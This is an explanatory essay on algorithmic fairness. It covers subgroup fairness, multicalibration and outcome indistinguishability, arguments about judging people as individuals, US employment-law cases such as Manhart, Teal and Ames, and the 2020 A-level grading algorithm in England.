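Subgroup fairness extends the ordinary group tests to combinations of groups. Suppose a lender has 25 applicants from each of four groups: black men, black women, white men and white women. It approves every black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. Approval rates are 50% for each race and 50% for each sex, but no black woman gets a loan. Binns notes that researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. A subgroup test would reveal the disparity because it compares approval or error rates across all the combinations on a list.

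Ten yes-or-no features produce more than 59,000 subgroups, because a subgroup may require, exclude or ignore each feature. Binns warns that testing every subgroup is impractical and may lead a model to fit chance patterns in the data. The version of the test that Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. If a subgroup containing 1% of applicants has an approval rate 20 points below the average, the gap counts as 0.2 points, and a lender with a tolerance of one point could ignore it. The test also doesn't limit how the lender treats different people inside a subgroup.

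Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, does for calibration what subgroup fairness does for approval rates. The designer lists cohorts, which may overlap and may include score bands within a group, such as women with a score of 0.8. In each listed cohort, the average score must be within a small margin of the share of members who turn out positive.

An algorithm can achieve this by finding a cohort whose average score is wrong, correcting that cohort's scores and then looking for another. Each correction lowers the model's overall squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

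Suppose the list in Hu's example contains men and women. The first correction lowers the women's scores from 0.8 to 0.675 and raises the men's to 0.925. Emily's score is now closer to 0.7, the rate for young white women. Across the eight kinds of people, the average squared gap between score and actual rate falls by about 70%. But the scores of black 35-year-olds of both sexes, which were exactly right at 0.8, are now off by 0.125. The designer can fix this by adding the combinations of race, age and sex to the list, and Emily's score then becomes about 0.7. If she also has a disability that affects her risk, the designer needs to add combinations that include disability.

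According to Roth and Tolbert, the amount of data multicalibration needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of cohorts, though it also grows as the rarest cohort gets smaller. A designer can therefore include thousands of large cohorts but not very small ones. Multicalibration makes the average right in each cohort on the list, to within the permitted error. It doesn't guarantee this for cohorts that aren't on the list, or for one person. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate but denies that it gives scores a single meaning, because an imperfect model's errors must still affect somebody.

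Roth and Tolbert describe outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021, as a generalisation of multicalibration. It compares people's real outcomes with outcomes simulated by weighted coin tosses, so that someone with a score of 0.7 "repays" with probability 0.7. The scores pass if no test in a chosen family can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones. One test might check whether young renters default more often in reality than in the simulation. More powerful tests may also use the scores, or even the model's code.

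A model that passes all of those tests has met a demanding standard, but its scores can still be wrong for individuals. Suppose circumstances already determine whether each borrower in a large group will repay, and nothing in the lender's records distinguishes the 70% who will from the 30% who won't. A model that gives all of them 0.7 would pass any test limited to those records, although each borrower's real chance of repaying was 1 or 0.

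Roth and Tolbert concede that data can't determine one person's probability, but argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models seem equally good, but one scores a group of 1,000 applicants at 0.7 and the other scores them at 0.5. Those applicants form a cohort. If 600 repay, both models were wrong by 0.1, and if 700 repay, the second was wrong by 0.2. However many repay, at least one model is off by 0.1 or more, so the lender can correct it and then look for the next disagreement.

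They estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 34,000 records would be enough for two reasonably accurate models to give predictions within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. This is a good answer to a lender that says it must choose between models arbitrarily. It is less help to the remaining 5%, who could number 5,000 in a pool of 100,000. The correction also depends on outcomes, which a lender lacks for anyone it refused.

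### The demand to be judged as an individual

Some people object to being judged by other people's records at all. Hinsch imagines a well-qualified woman whose prospective employer expects her to leave early, because more women than men give up such careers for family reasons. She has never considered doing so, and tells the employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" Adding more features to the prediction may not satisfy her because, as Hinsch points out, her sex could still count against her even if everything else in her record counted in her favour.

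Binns uses the term individual justice for the idea that decision-makers should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances instead of by generalising about groups. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Binns traces it to Aristotle, who thought that some matters, including human behaviour, don't allow correct general pronouncements. Individual justice is in some tension with the maxim of treating like cases alike, which also goes back to Aristotle.

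Binns argues that individual fairness doesn't meet her demand. Two people with the same recorded features are at distance 0 under the similarity metric, so they must get the same chances, however different their lives are in other ways. In effect, people at the same point in the metric space form a very small group, and the model scores each of them based on what happened to earlier people like them. Binns therefore describes individual fairness as a kind of group generalisation.

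The two ideas can conflict. Suppose the loan applicant at 0.59 has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the application form doesn't ask about future work. A loan officer hears about the contract and approves her. An auditor whose metric uses only the form would see that the lender had refused somebody with an identical file, and would report a violation. Adding the contract to the metric would solve this, but the contract would then be one more feature from which the lender generalises.

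Binns shows that individual fairness does not deliver individual justice, but the same argument also raises a doubt about individual justice. The loan officer who counts the contract in the applicant's favour relies on what usually happens to people who sign such contracts. Hinsch calls this kind of inference a universal strategy, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge a stranger's future without it.

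A story that Roth and Tolbert retell suggests what people may really be objecting to. John Hope Franklin, a black historian, was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so race was some evidence of who worked there. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin told her to ask one of them. Judging people by their uniforms is also a generalisation, and Franklin was recommending it. She was wrong to judge him by his race when much better evidence was in plain view.

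On this reading, institutions can act on the demand. A lender can look for better evidence before relying on a crude average, and let applicants add facts the form left out. Binns notes that a human reviewer may be able to consider circumstances an algorithm can't. But reviewers cost money, and they also generalise.

### True averages in American employment law

Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have had to decide what this means when an employer's generalisation about a group is true.

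In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, service and salary. Because women live longer than men on average, and so would collect for longer, it made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. This higher rate applied to every woman, including those who would die young.

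The U.S. Supreme Court held that the surcharge was unlawful. It accepted the figures about lifespan but ruled that even "a true generalization about the class" doesn't justify disadvantaging a woman to whom it doesn't apply. The department argued that without the surcharge its 10,000 male employees would subsidise the women. The Court replied that insurance always works this way, with healthy people subsidising the less healthy and unmarried workers subsidising the pensions of married ones. It also noted that part of the difference in lifespan might be due to men smoking more.

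The surcharge was calibrated, roughly in Hedden's sense. It matched what each group cost on average, but it was unlawful because the department used sex to set it. Equal contributions are also based on a cohort's average cost, but the cohort is all employees. If everyone had the same salary and the fund needed the same total, each man would pay about 2.5% more than before and each woman about 11% less. *Manhart* therefore rules out one reference class without requiring employers to predict each person's lifespan. The Court also left employers free to set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy whatever pension they could get on the open market.

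*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a two-stage selection process. Four black employees of a state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job they had to pass a written test, and they failed. The state later chose whom to promote from those who had passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.17%) | 206 (79.54%) |
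| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |

The black pass rate was about 68% of the white one, below the four-fifths threshold. But the final result favoured black candidates, and the state offered this "bottom line" as a complete defence. The Court rejected it by five votes to four. The majority held that the statute mainly protects the individual employee, so an employer can't excuse a barrier to some black workers by treating other black workers well. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills needed for the job.

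The last row of the table supports the majority. The state made up for the test solely by promoting more of the black candidates who had passed, which did not help the 22 who had failed.

Justice Powell objected in dissent that the four employees had used group figures to prove discrimination, so the state should be able to answer with group figures. He had a point about the evidence. If black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 10 of the 48 would still have failed. The test excluded about 12 more than that, but the figures can't show whether any of the four was among those 12. The majority didn't need to know why any of the four had failed, because it used the group's pass rate as a reason to make the state justify its test. That is a much easier inference than working out why one person failed.

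In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the lower courts had used a generalisation about employers against a woman who was suing hers. Marlean Ames, who is heterosexual, alleged that the department had denied her a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The courts ruled against her because she hadn't offered extra evidence that the department was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". Five federal appeals courts applied this rule, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Ames v. Ohio Dep't of Youth Servs*.

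The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. According to Dechert's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Heightened Pleading Requirements for "Majority Group" Discrimination Claims*, the Court held that the words "any individual" leave no room for special requirements that apply only to majority-group plaintiffs. Discrimination against majorities may well be rarer, but that doesn't allow a court to demand more proof from each person who alleges it. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames's employer had discriminated against her.

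### The 2020 A-level grades

In 2020, students in England received grades based largely on other students' results. Universities use A-levels, the exams that most English applicants take at about 18, to decide whom to admit. On 18 March the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. The exams regulator, Ofqual, explained in its *Executive summary* (2020) that each student was to get the grade he or she would most likely have achieved.

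Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam boards then standardised the grades. The exam board Pearson set out the method in a diagram, *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020). For each school and subject, it worked roughly like this:

1. Take the spread of grades that the school's students got from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust it if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than those students had.
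3. Give out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order, starting at the top.

Suppose a class has 20 students, and the first two steps predict 10% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 20% Ds. The top two students get As, the next six get Bs, and so on. The third student gets a B even if her teachers thought she deserved an A. Nobody gets an A*, the highest grade, even if the best student is the strongest the school has ever taught. She might have got an A* for the same work at a school with a better record.

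The predicted spread might have been quite accurate for the class as a whole. Before the results came out, one critic warned that the system would judge students on their schools' past attainment "and not on individual merit", and that it would hurt schools that were improving. (The warning appears in correspondence that Schools Week (2021) published after a freedom of information request.)

Small classes had too few past results for the method to work. In classes of about five or fewer, students got their teachers' grades unchanged, and in classes of up to about 15 the boards combined the teachers' grades with the statistical prediction. This made statistical sense because the results of three or four earlier students are very weak evidence of how a new student will do. But teachers' grades were usually higher than the predictions, so a student in a small class had an advantage over an equally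 able student in a large one.

When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had recommended. A comparison of social groups would have revealed little wrong. The regulator, Ofqual, reported in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups and, at the top two grades, larger for better-off students. These findings did not help a student whose complaint was about her school's record rather than her social class. According to *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual had also tried to identify students for whom the model might be unreliable, and later published a report on how it did so.

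On 17 August, after days of protest, the government and Ofqual stopped treating the calculated grades as a ceiling. Every student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This gave students the benefit of the doubt, much as Singh and Castillo would give inmates the lowest risk that any good model assigns. The policy was possible because the number of A grades isn't fixed, although places at each university are limited.

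The school's record could also have affected the higher grade. Teachers and managers had often checked their grades against the school's past results before submitting them, and some schools had told staff not to exceed those results. Teachers at one of those schools could have lowered a strong student's grade because of earlier students' results before any algorithm was applied, and the reversal did not restore it.
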